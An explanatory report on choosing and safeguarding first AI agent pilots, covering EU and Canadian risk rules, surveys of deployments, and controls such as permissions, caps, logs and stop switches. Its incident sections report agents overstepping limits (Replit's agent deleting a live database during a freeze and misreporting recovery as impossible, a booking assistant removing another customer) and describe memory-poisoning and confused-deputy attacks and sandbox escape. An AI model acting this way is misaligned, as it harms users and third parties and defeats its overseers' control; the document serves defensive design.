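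The draft is not entirely clear about agents. Under one paragraph, linked agents count as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Another could mean that no component of an agentic system can use the exceptions. The narrower reading makes more sense, because the broader one could make an interview scheduler high-risk just for being part of a larger agent. Until the Commission settles the wording, an organisation that relies on an exception for part of an agent takes some legal risk.

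### How "only preparatory" fails in recruitment

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job. Its agent extracts the qualifications from each application, scores it for suitability and sorts the list by score. The vendor calls this preparatory work because a recruiter can open any application and makes every decision.

Reading an application properly takes six minutes, so reading all 400 would take 40 hours. The recruiter has eight hours and reads only the top 80. For the applicant in 81st place, the ranking has the same effect as a rejection, even though nobody decided to reject them.

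Under the draft guidelines, this agent would be high-risk even if the recruiter had time to read every application. An agent that evaluates candidates is high-risk if it appreciably influences the decision, for instance by prioritising some applicants, whether or not the recruiter can override it. The Commission also treats analysis that affects who reaches the next stage as filtering. The score would probably count as profiling too, which would rule out every exception.

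In its guide to agentic AI, the Government of Canada warns that workload pressure can lead employees to treat recommendations or rankings as decisions. This is predictable in recruitment, where a large number of applications makes a ranking agent attractive but also makes its ranking harder for staff to check.

The employer could remove the score and list applications in order of arrival. A recruiter who stopped after 80 would still treat later applicants unfairly, but the agent would not have evaluated anyone. The Commission gives several examples of exempt tasks in recruitment:

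- organising information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search
- confirming an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register
- scheduling interviews according to people's availability and accessibility needs
- acknowledging that an application has arrived

These are better candidates for a light-touch pilot, provided that the employer does not connect them to a system that selects people.

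The Commission makes a similar distinction for benefit claims. An agent that only suggests which office should assess a claim is outside the list because it does not evaluate eligibility. An agent that flags possible fraud in sickness benefit claims is high-risk, even if a case handler investigates every flag, because a flag can delay or suspend a claim. Ranking claims by urgency is also high-risk because it affects when people receive help. The list protects only natural persons (human beings, not companies), so an agent that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement is outside it.

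### Canada's directive covers pilots

The Canadian directive applies to systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions, which are those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a system is covered even if an officer makes the final decision, and gives résumé screening and recommendations on benefit claims as examples. The directive also covers any pilot whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, however few.

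Canada's directive is in some respects broader than the EU's high-risk list. The Commission would exempt an agent that only summarises medical reports for a case handler who also reviews the relevant information in them. In Canada, an agent that summarises client information falls under the directive if officers use the summary to determine eligibility. A system covered by the directive is not necessarily high-impact, but the department must assess its impact. Simple clerical checks, such as whether a form is complete, can be exempt in the EU and are outside the Canadian directive.

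The directive does not cover experiments in a test environment whose results play no part in decisions about real clients. Shadow running appears to be exempt as long as staff keep the agent's decisions out of the real process, though the guide does not mention it by name. A department that intends to launch the system must still plan for compliance during testing, and privacy and security rules apply throughout.

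### Calculating a Canadian impact score

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire that places each system in one of four levels. Departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If they earn at least 80% of the mitigation points, they deduct 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the level.

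The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out the consequences of each level. The table combines the current score bands with the requirements in the directive's 2023 version.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Final decision | Special approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or no impact; reversible and brief | System may decide | None |
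| II | 26–50% | Moderate impact; probably reversible and short-term | System may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | High impact; ongoing and hard to reverse | Human must decide | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high impact; irreversible and perpetual | Human must decide | Treasury Board |

The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025. Its summary of the main changes, in *Progress on AI in government*, covers transparency, accountability, testing and monitoring, and does not mention a change to who must make the final decision. A department should still confirm the requirements in the current text.

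Suppose a department wants an agent to rank benefit claims and recommend approval or refusal. The agent scores 95 out of 169 for risk, or 56%. It earns 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79%, which is just too low for the deduction. The agent is therefore at Level III, and an officer must make every final decision.

With one more mitigation point, the department would have 62 out of 77, or about 81%. It could then deduct 15% from its risk score:

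**95 × 0.85 = 80.75, and 80.75 ÷ 169 = 48%**

The agent would now be at Level II. Under the 2023 requirements, it could decide claims without an officer, although a wrong refusal would hurt a claimant as much as before. The deduction can do the same for any system with a risk score between about 86 and 99. The department would need to complete a new assessment to claim the lower level, but a single point is a weak reason to remove an officer from the decision.

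Adding up the points also lets low risk in one area hide high risk in another, as in the World Economic Forum's readiness scores. The questions about impact on people are worth at most 52 points. A system with the worst answer to every one of them and no other risk points would score 31%, which is Level II. Real systems are unlikely to score so unevenly, but a department should check the impact answers separately before relying on the total.

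The Government of Canada also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on risk questions a department that knows little about a vendor's agent may get a lower risk score than one that has investigated it. Departments must complete the assessment again before launch, and can then correct the answers they did not know the first time.

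### What the human has to do

At Levels III and IV, the 2023 directive requires specific points at which a person can intervene, and it requires a person to make the final decision. It also requires training employees to review, explain and oversee the system. But it sets no minimum time or standard for reviewing a case. An officer who accepts every recommendation after a glance could arguably meet the rule that a human must decide, even though the ranking determines who is paid.

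In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that "proper" human review, under the exception for detecting patterns in past decisions, must be meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer has to consider the evidence behind the original decision together with the system's output. The system should also explain the discrepancy it has found, since a bare flag gives the reviewer little to examine.

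The exemption for summaries of medical reports depends on a similar check, as does the exemption for a tool that transcribes and summarises an interview. The interview exemption applies only if the case handler was present and can check the summary. In both cases, the case handler has access to evidence that did not come from the tool.

This affects staffing. If a medical file takes 15 minutes to check and an officer must close 60 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the officer has half the time needed. The department could assign a second officer or halve the number of claims in the pilot. If it does neither, officers will have to rely on the summaries alone, and the department will find it hard to argue that the agent's work is only preparatory.

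## Which domains have organisations tried first, and how did the agents do?

Organisations have mostly tried agents first in software development, IT, finance and office administration. These domains carry some risk themselves, since many of the agents handle confidential records. Developers have reduced the risk mainly by limiting what the agent may do and having people check its work. The agents' performance is much harder to establish, because most of the evidence comes from people who build agents or sell related services, and they publish few error rates.

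### What developers report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents what their agents do and how they control them. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses. Their main results use the 86 responses about agents in a pilot or in production. Respondents could skip questions, so most percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers.

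Among 69 agents, 48% were used in technology, 44% in finance and banking and 42% in corporate services, with some agents in more than one category. The agents covered 26 domains in all, including retail and healthcare. About half (52%) mainly served an organisation's own employees, 40% served outside customers, and the rest served other software. Interviewed teams said they deployed internally first because errors had milder consequences there and staff were available to check the output. Dayos also started internally, with its own employees' IT tickets.

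Most of the agents run only briefly on their own, which leaves less room for errors to build up. Of 60 agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also set the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely.

Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation. Of these, 74% have people check whether outputs are correct, 52% use a second language model as a judge, and 42% use fixed rules; many combine these methods. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of test tasks with known answers) and relied on methods such as user feedback and monitoring. In the survey, only 39% compared their agent with the software or staff that would otherwise do the work. The others have little basis for claiming that their agent makes fewer mistakes than the old process.

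The six cyber security agencies advise keeping agents to non-sensitive tasks, but Pan and colleagues found that 69% of the agents in their survey retrieve confidential data. Read-only access does not stop an agent from revealing such data to the wrong person.

The sample probably over-represents careful and successful teams. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks and events for agent developers, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and every agent in the main results had at least reached a pilot. The 74% figure is also based on only 31 answers, which would give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even in a random sample. The interviewed teams used models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, and developers may have loosened their limits since then. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how developers work, not as fixed estimates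 of how common each practice is.

### What usage data shows about oversight

Usage data avoids some of these problems because it records what agents did, whether or not their developers would have agreed to an interview. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. A tool call is a single use of a software tool, such as reading a file or sending a message. Claude classified each call because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the data themselves.

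About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. In 73% of the calls, a person appeared to be involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible.

The 0.8% figure is the share of calls that are irreversible, and the share of tasks that include an irreversible call could be much higher. If a customer service agent makes 99 calls to look up records and prepare a reply, then one to email the customer, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but every task includes an irreversible call. In the whole sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 actions.

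Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, and no other domain accounted for more than a few percent. Coding agents make many calls per task, so this overstates their share of deployments. Because so many of the calls involve coding, the averages also mostly describe work that people can test before release. In a later study, Anthropic reported that the share of code projects on GitHub with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

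The true share could be higher or lower than 73%. The researchers treat the figure as an upper bound because their checks found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. However, a customer's staff may review the output later, which Anthropic's data would not show. Some calls came from tests rather than real work, and the data covers only one company's models.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (the periods between the agent starting work and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

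The company suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but the data does not show that they supervise the agent better. Users who approve every step have less reason to interrupt, so interruptions would rise somewhat once they stopped doing so, even if they paid no more attention. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who distrust the agent may stop using it long before their 750th session. The interruption rate also does not measure how many errors users missed.

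Human involvement in the customers' agents was lower on more complex work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical as tasks get longer. This is a reason to keep pilot tasks short, since supervision may otherwise weaken where the agent is more likely to fail. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although the researchers warn that it may not stop at the right moments.

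Anthropic concludes that rules should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. However, the company sells agents and benefits if customers find them convenient. Its argument is also strongest for software, where a developer can run the code to see whether it works. The researchers acknowledge that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. A benefits office could not safely assume that its staff would notice a wrong decision as readily as a programmer notices a failed test.

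### How many firms have expanded their use

The firms moving beyond pilots are mainly large ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of more than $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

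An organisation that has scaled agents in one function may barely use them elsewhere. Across organisations of all sizes, no more than 12% of respondents reported agents at scale in any one function. Scaled use was most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, which is consistent with the developer survey.

The effect on earnings is much less clear. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same share as in 2025. About 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and described AI's value as significant. These figures cover every kind of AI, including chatbots, so they cannot show whether agents are profitable.

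By contrast, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. Both results can be true, because an employer still pays the same salary when an agent saves an employee three hours a week. Earnings rise only if the employee uses those hours to bring in money or help the employer avoid a cost. A pilot team that reports "hours saved" should therefore also record what people did with them.

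All these answers are self-reported. Respondents may not know how much of their organisation's profit comes from AI, and several of them could work for the same company. McKinsey also earns money advising companies on how to adopt AI. The bigger gap for someone choosing a first domain is that Tinkoff and colleagues measure how widely organisations use agents, not how often the agents make harmful mistakes.

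### Four uses compared

Individual cases show more clearly how organisations limit what an agent can do in a given domain. Three of the four cases below come from anonymous teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. The fourth is a planned pilot for job seekers on GOV.UK, the UK government's website.

| Use | Reason for choosing it | What the agent can do | What people do | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
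| Insurance approvals for medical care | Paperwork takes clinicians away from their main work | Looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in a fixed order | Experts check low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the rest | In use, with no error rate |
| Sorting software incidents | Diagnosis takes up engineers' time | Reads system information and writes bug reports, but cannot change live systems | Engineers review the reports | In use, with no error rate |
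| Maintaining computer infrastructure | Not stated, but automated tests give quick feedback | Explores freely and makes changes inside a sandbox | Developers rely on automated tests before changes go live | In use, with no error rate |
| Advising job seekers on GOV.UK | The government wants to support people at important moments in life | Gives career advice, explains support and directs people to services | Users control what it remembers and can opt out | None in the launch announcements |

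The insurance agent works in the most sensitive of the three anonymous domains, because it uses medical records and a mistake can delay a patient's treatment. The team limited the agent to a fixed procedure and signed a contract that stops the model provider from training on patients' data. But the team learns about some errors only later, from financial losses or delayed approvals, so results that look good may include undiscovered mistakes.

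Random checks help, but a small sample can miss rare errors. Suppose the agent prepares 1,000 requests, a second model rates 900 of them as high-confidence, and 18 of those 900 (2%) are wrong. If experts check a random 5% of the 900, or 45 requests, they can expect to see about one of the 18 errors.

The interviewed teams also reported that even agents that take minutes to finish a task work about ten times faster than people. The gain for staff is smaller because they have to check the agent's work. For example, a clinician who needs 30 minutes to prepare a request might spend ten minutes checking one that the agent prepared in three. The agent then saves 20 minutes, or two thirds of the clinician's time, and less if some requests need to be redone.

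The incident agent is a safer design because its main limit does not depend on anyone's attention. It reaches the company's systems through a restricted interface that hides live details, and it has no permission to change those systems. A wrong diagnosis can waste an engineer's time or send them to the wrong fault, but the agent cannot cause an outage by applying a bad fix. Another interviewed team lets its agent recommend repairs for engineers to carry out, which could save more time but makes the engineers' judgement more important.

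The infrastructure agent has the most autonomy. Its team is the only one of the 20 that lets an agent explore without a set sequence of tasks. The team can allow this because the agent works in a sandbox and its changes must pass automated tests before they reach live systems. These tests are faster and more consistent than a person, but they find only the faults that developers thought to test for.

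### The GOV.UK pilot

Unlike the other three agents, the GOV.UK agent will serve the public directly. Anthropic is building it with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It will give job seekers personal advice, help them find training and direct them to suitable services. It will also remember earlier conversations so that people don't have to repeat themselves, which means it will hold more sensitive data.

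In January 2026, DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* described the agent as entirely optional and announced that its pilot would start later that year. According to Anthropic's announcement, the government will test the agent before a wider rollout. Both announcements describe plans, so they provide no evidence about how well the agent works.

Employment advice can carry risk even though the agent does not decide who gets a job or a benefit. Someone who receives wrong advice about financial support could miss a payment, and might not know the rules well enough to notice the error. Anthropic explains how users can control their data but does not mention staff checking the advice before users see it. Users who distrust the agent can opt out, but this does little to protect someone who believes a wrong answer.

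Public bodies also find it hard to evaluate language models' answers, especially when they lack a set of questions that staff have answered correctly, according to Tennison's (2026) *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*. This applies even when the model retrieves official information before it replies. Tennison adds that a disclaimer might arguably be enough for a private company, but wrong advice from the government can harm people who follow it and reduce trust in public services.

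The government launched a simpler tool, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance, about 18 months after announcing a private trial. The Government Digital Service (GDS) announced the trial in November 2024, and DSIT's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* announced the launch in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. Such a tool is a useful first stage for an agent because staff can check whether its answers match the guidance. But its results would not show whether an agent can choose the right service for a particular person or use its memory of them safely.

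In a separate project in Liverpool, government engineers will build tools that help local advisers identify 16 to 24-year-olds who need support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026). Trained staff will always make the decisions about that support, and the partners will complete privacy assessments before they use personal information. The work starts in January 2027.

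Advisers who know the local services are better placed than a job seeker to spot bad advice, but they can only correct what they see. If a tool suggests 50 people to contact and leaves out someone who needs help, the adviser may never look at that person's case. To find such errors, the Liverpool team would have to check some of the young people the tool did not flag.

### What failed pilots would add

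The three anonymous agents that went into use have narrow permissions or a sandbox, and each has its output checked before it can do much damage. These features are sensible, but the cases don't prove that they caused the success. Pan and colleagues cite research in which agent deployments often fail or fall short of expectations, but their own main sample includes only agents that reached a pilot.

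Suppose 100 organisations start pilots, and 70 of them limit the agent to ten steps. If half the pilots in each group fail, 35 of the 50 successful pilots have the limit. A survey of only the successful pilots would find that 70% use the limit, even though it made no difference to their chance of success. To measure the limit's effect, researchers would also need to know how many of the failed pilots used it.

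Tinkoff and colleagues compared more and less successful organisations. Nearly three quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. High performers were also more likely to have decided when a person must check an AI system's output. But there were only 92 respondents in the high-performing group, and its definition depends on profits from all kinds of AI, not only agents. Well-managed companies may be better at both earning money and setting rules for review.

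We cannot yet rank insurance, incident response and job advice by how often agents fail, because these sources have no common measure of error. We also cannot tell whether organisations that began with low-risk work did better later than those that did not. Companies have little reason to publish a failed pilot, and even successful teams often have no measurements of the process they replaced.

An organisation can avoid the last problem in its own pilot by measuring the existing process first. If staff make 20 errors in 500 requests, the agent has to beat an error rate of 4%, and the organisation can compare how serious the agent's errors are with how serious the staff's were. It should also decide in advance which result would end the pilot, because a team that has spent months building an agent may be tempted to call almost any result a success.

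## How does a low-risk task turn into a serious failure, and which limits prevent it?

A low-risk task can lead to serious harm if the agent makes a promise that the organisation has to keep, holds more permissions than it needs, works in a system that other people depend on, or becomes important to other systems without anyone reviewing its access. Software limits can prevent much of this harm, but no single limit covers all four cases.

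### The agent's words bind the organisation

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused to pay.

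In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

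The chatbot caused this loss only by giving information, so barring it from changing records or making payments would not have prevented the loss. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence of how reliable language models are. A small-claims decision in one Canadian province also does not settle the law elsewhere. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology, and a company should expect a similar argument if its agent misleads a customer.

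The sum was small because only one customer filed a claim. If 500 customers relied on the same wrong answer and each lost $650.88, the total would be $325,440. Linking to the correct policy did not protect Air Canada, but a company can reduce the risk by having the agent show approved wording on prices, refunds and deadlines instead of writing its own.

### The agent's permissions exceed its task

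In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes. The agent also wrote that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin recovered it.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, its answers described running unauthorised commands and panicking at empty search results. These answers are weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that does not match what led to the action.

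The agent's access is a better explanation. In his account on SaaStr, the site of the software business community he founded, Lemkin says the biggest problem was the agent's direct access to live databases during development. The agent could have built his application using a copy of the data. The freeze was an instruction, and it did not stop the agent's commands from reaching the live database.

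Most of the published details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this "unacceptable". He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. When heise online published *Artificial intelligence*, the separation was still in beta, and Replit expected it to reach all users within a few weeks.

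### Other people depend on the same system

Bookings are usually easy to reverse, but they can affect strangers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an incident that ABC News reported on 10 August 2026. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this.

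The directorate connects this with specification gaming, or meeting the letter of a goal but not its intention. The user had not approved removing anyone else. The other customer had no part in deciding to use an agent and might never have learned why they lost their place. The booking system could have prevented this by letting each user, and any agent acting for them, change only that user's own bookings.

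Press reports also linked a disruption at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to the company's coding agent, Kiro. Amazon disputed this and blamed misconfigured access controls. Tighter access controls would make sense under either explanation.

An agent can also disrupt a shared system by overloading it. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, a small fault makes several linked agents keep revising their plans and passing unclear tasks to each other. Their requests strain the system, parts of it fail, and some agents start to invent results that others accept as true. A limit on requests per minute would slow such a loop and give staff time to notice it.

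### Reliance on the agent grows unnoticed

In another hypothetical example from the same agencies, an organisation uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.

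An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the procurement agent uses, and can use the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The organisation's logs show a trusted agent doing what looks like normal work, so staff take longer to notice the attack. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting for them.

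In this scenario, the agent's permissions were too broad from the start and never changed. But more agents came to trust it, so a single compromise could do more damage. The Government of Canada advises departments to reassess the risks when an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change. A new system may start relying on the agent's output without changing any of these, so an organisation should also reassess the risks when that happens.

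Permissions that expire are another safeguard. If the agent's access ends on the last day of the pilot, someone has to decide whether to renew it. The agencies also recommend checking an agent's authority at each request, because a permission that was reasonable at launch may not be months later.

### Canada's two principles

The Government of Canada's guide to agentic AI sets out two principles for limiting agents. Bounded autonomy means setting tight, explicit limits on the agent's data, tools, permissions and scope, which makes a harmful action less likely. Recoverability means people can pause or stop the agent and quickly return its work to a safe state, which reduces the damage if a harmful action still happens.

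The guide gives the example of a government service agent that drafts replies to clients and sends their requests to the right team. The agent is only supposed to draft, but during a busy period it starts closing tickets because the ticketing system can mark them as resolved after certain replies or transfers. Some clients receive incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their cases. The guide names no department or date, so the example is best treated as an illustration.

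In the guide's safer version, the agent has a short list of allowed actions and no permission to send final replies or change a ticket's status. If it triggers a closure, it pauses automatically and alerts the team. Employees have a one-click stop button and a tested way to reopen the affected tickets. The agent still triggers some closures during a later surge, but staff quickly find and correct them.

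The safer version needs both principles because the "draft only" limit can fail. A team may remove the agent's permission to close tickets but overlook another permitted action that closes them as a side effect. Before launch, the team should check what each permitted action triggers in the connected software.

### Why a permission is stronger than an instruction

A company that never wants its agent to delete customer records could write "never delete a record" in the agent's instructions, or it could give the agent an account without permission to delete anything.

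A model reads an instruction not to delete records along with the user's request, earlier messages and any documents it has opened. It will usually comply, but it may misinterpret the instruction, give it too little weight during a long task, or follow a prompt injection instead. If the agent's account has no right to delete records, the model can still generate a deletion request, but the database will reject it. This permission check is ordinary software, so its result does not depend on how the request is worded or what the model has read.

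If the model broke the instruction in one task out of 10,000, the company could expect five wrongful deletions in 50,000 tasks. A correctly configured permission would prevent all five. IMDA therefore recommends blocking access to a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. If the agent has to follow a procedure, IMDA considers it more robust to build the sequence into the software.

Permissions also have weaknesses, because staff can configure them wrongly and some rules require judgment. Permissions can block every deletion from a database, for example, but they can't detect a misleading reply to a customer. IMDA accepts that a second model may work better when a fixed rule can't define the harm, such as when detecting offensive content.

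The Government of Canada recommends read-only access by default, which lets an agent view information and prepare drafts. A department can add permission to send, update or publish only for the step that needs it. Tools can be limited in the same way. In IMDA's example, a coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation may not need to search the web. Removing the search tool also removes one way for an attacker's text to reach the model.

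### OpenClaw and broad default access

OpenClaw, a free agent platform that works through chat applications such as WhatsApp and Slack, gives agents broad access by default. According to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), an OpenClaw agent starts with the same privileges as the account that installs it. If a manager installs it on a work laptop, the agent can open every file the manager can, including any saved passwords. It may also accept instructions from anyone in a shared Slack channel.

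By late April 2026, a public database listed over 400 security vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, more than 10 of them critical. Developers have fixed many of these, but people continue to find new ones. IMDA advises against using the open-source version for critical systems or sensitive data. For experiments, its recommendations include the following:

- Run the agent on a dedicated device or in a separate cloud environment.
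- Use several agents with narrow roles instead of one that can reach everything.
- Give each agent its own accounts, without administrator rights.
- Send its outgoing traffic through a gateway that controls which services it can contact and how often.
- Keep real passwords in the gateway, which adds them to approved requests so that the agent never sees them.

Separation can fail even when an organisation has planned for it. IMDA warns that containers, a common way of isolating programs on one machine, share parts of the operating system and may let an agent escape. Another setting may also override network restrictions. In 2026, test agents reached outside systems even though developers had thought the agents were isolated.

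IMDA based its recommendations on the experience of government bodies and companies such as Grab and Microsoft, and it does not measure how much each recommendation reduces incidents. It acknowledges that limiting a personal assistant's access to information can make it less useful, because it needs a lot of information to do its job. If these limits make an assistant useless, the organisation should choose another task for its first pilot instead of relaxing them.

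### What a cap on refunds can and cannot limit

Caps restrict how much an agent can do even when it has permission to act. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to $50 each, with no more than 40 refunds a day. Even if every refund is wrong, the most the shop can lose directly is:

**40 × $50 = $2,000 a day**

Over a pilot of 20 working days, the loss could still reach $40,000 if nobody noticed. A further cap of $5,000 for the whole pilot would stop the agent during the third day at the maximum rate. The payment system, not the agent, has to count the refunds across all copies of the agent, because three copies with separate allowances could pay out $6,000 a day. The shop also needs a limit for each order, or the agent could split a $200 refund into four payments of $50.

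Terminal 3, a data privacy company, describes a similar control on the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises a maximum total, set at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks any payment outside the authorised limits. It also keeps salaries and bank details away from the agent, which receives only reference codes for employees. This is the company's own account, which IMDA publishes as a case study. A ceiling on the total would not catch a run that paid two employees each other's salaries.

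The shop's $2,000 limit covers only the money the agent pays out. If the agent can read every customer's account, a single reply could disclose one customer's address and order history to another. The shop can reduce this risk by letting the agent open only the account of the customer it is helping.

The cap also doesn't limit what the agent promises. The agent could tell 300 customers to expect a $400 refund without issuing any of them. The payment system would record no loss, but the shop would owe $120,000 if it had to honour the promises, as Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt. To prevent this, an ordinary program could write the confirmation messages and include only refunds the payment system has already approved.

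### Undo steps tested beforehand

An undo step is useful only if staff know that it works and how long it takes. Lemkin recovered his data even though the agent's output had wrongly stated that recovery was impossible. He said he would challenge such a statement in future. A team that had practised restoring its database would not have to rely on the agent's output to know whether recovery was possible.

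A test can also show how much data a recovery would lose. Suppose a company backs up its booking system at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the bookings at 4 p.m. Restoring the backup would bring back the old bookings but lose 14 hours of changes by customers and staff. The company could back up the system every hour during the pilot, or keep a separate record of changes so that staff can re-enter them.

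Restoring data may not be enough if an attacker has tampered with the agent's memory. IMDA describes an attack that uses two harmless-looking instructions. The first is to collect all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and the second is to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Once both are in the agent's memory, preparing the next financial report can leak the data. Restarting the agent would not remove the instructions. The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, from Singapore's cyber security agency (CSA), recommends rebuilding the agent's environment from a known safe version and, where relevant, checking its memory and connected services.

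When staff cannot fully undo an action, the Government of Canada suggests previews, human approval, and ways to correct the result or notify the people affected.

### Logs and a stop control outside the agent's reach

To repair the damage, staff need a reliable record of what the agent did. In another of the six agencies' hypothetical examples, an agent that installs security updates can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend keeping agents separate from the logs, denying them write access, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

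By default, OpenClaw saves its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so IMDA advises moving them to permanent storage. Even complete logs can be misleading. In the procurement example, the attacker's payments appeared under the agent's name, so the log should also record which person or tool prompted each action.

The stop control has to be outside the agent as well. Withdrawing the agent's access works whether or not the model responds, whereas typing "stop" into the chat only gives the model another instruction. IMDA does not consider an agent contained if it can disable its own stop control. The control should also cancel work the agent has already passed to other software, such as queued emails.

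A stop control works better when the agent's speed is also capped. If an agent sends 100 wrong appointment reminders a minute and staff take ten minutes to notice and stop it, 1,000 customers receive one, compared with 50 if the agent is capped at five a minute.

IMDA recommends testing these limits before launch by deliberately attempting actions that they should block. For the shop's refund agent, the tests could look like this:

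| Limit | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Try to delete a customer record | The database refuses |
| Caps | Request a $51 refund, then a 41st refund in one day | The payment system rejects both |
| Separation | Try to reach the live database from the test environment | The connection fails |
| Undo | Delete sample records and restore them | Staff finish within the planned time |
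| Logs | Try to edit a log entry | The log system refuses |
| Stop control | Stop the agent halfway through a batch of messages | No more messages go out, including queued ones |

The tester should ask the agent to perform the forbidden actions and also attempt them directly from the agent's account. If the model declines to delete a record, the database never receives the command, so the tester still doesn't know whether the account's permissions would have blocked it.

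## Where should people review the agent's work, and what happens to an escalated case?

People should review an agent's work before any action that could do serious harm or that staff cannot easily undo. For minor, reversible actions, they can check a sample afterwards. Software limits cannot replace this review. For example, a $50 limit on refunds would still allow a $40 refund that the customer doesn't deserve. When a case goes to a person, the agent should wait for that person's decision before acting, and it should not act if nobody decides in time.

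### Five places for a review

Suppose an agent handles 400 cases a day and takes five actions in each. A reviewer needs one minute to read a plan, 30 seconds to approve one action and six minutes to examine a whole case.

| Review | What it prevents | Staff time per day | When it is too late | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | Work towards the wrong goal | 6.7 hours | The error arises while the agent carries out the plan | Long tasks whose steps staff can undo |
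| Approve every action | Any wrong step the reviewer recognises | 16.7 hours | Several steps look harmless but do harm together | Short tasks with severe consequences, and the first days of a pilot |
| Approve one risky action per case | Serious or irreversible steps, such as payments | 3.3 hours | The harmful action is not on the list | Routine work with a few risky steps |
| Check 5% of cases afterwards | Repetition of the same error | 2 hours | The error has already done harm that staff cannot undo | Low-severity, reversible work |
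| Take over exceptions (15% of cases) | A forced answer to a case the agent cannot handle | 6 hours | Nobody recognises the case as an exception | Routine work with occasional hard cases |

Approving every action would take more than two full-time reviewers, who would spend most of the day agreeing to harmless steps. IMDA warns that constant approval requests lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop paying proper attention to the requests.

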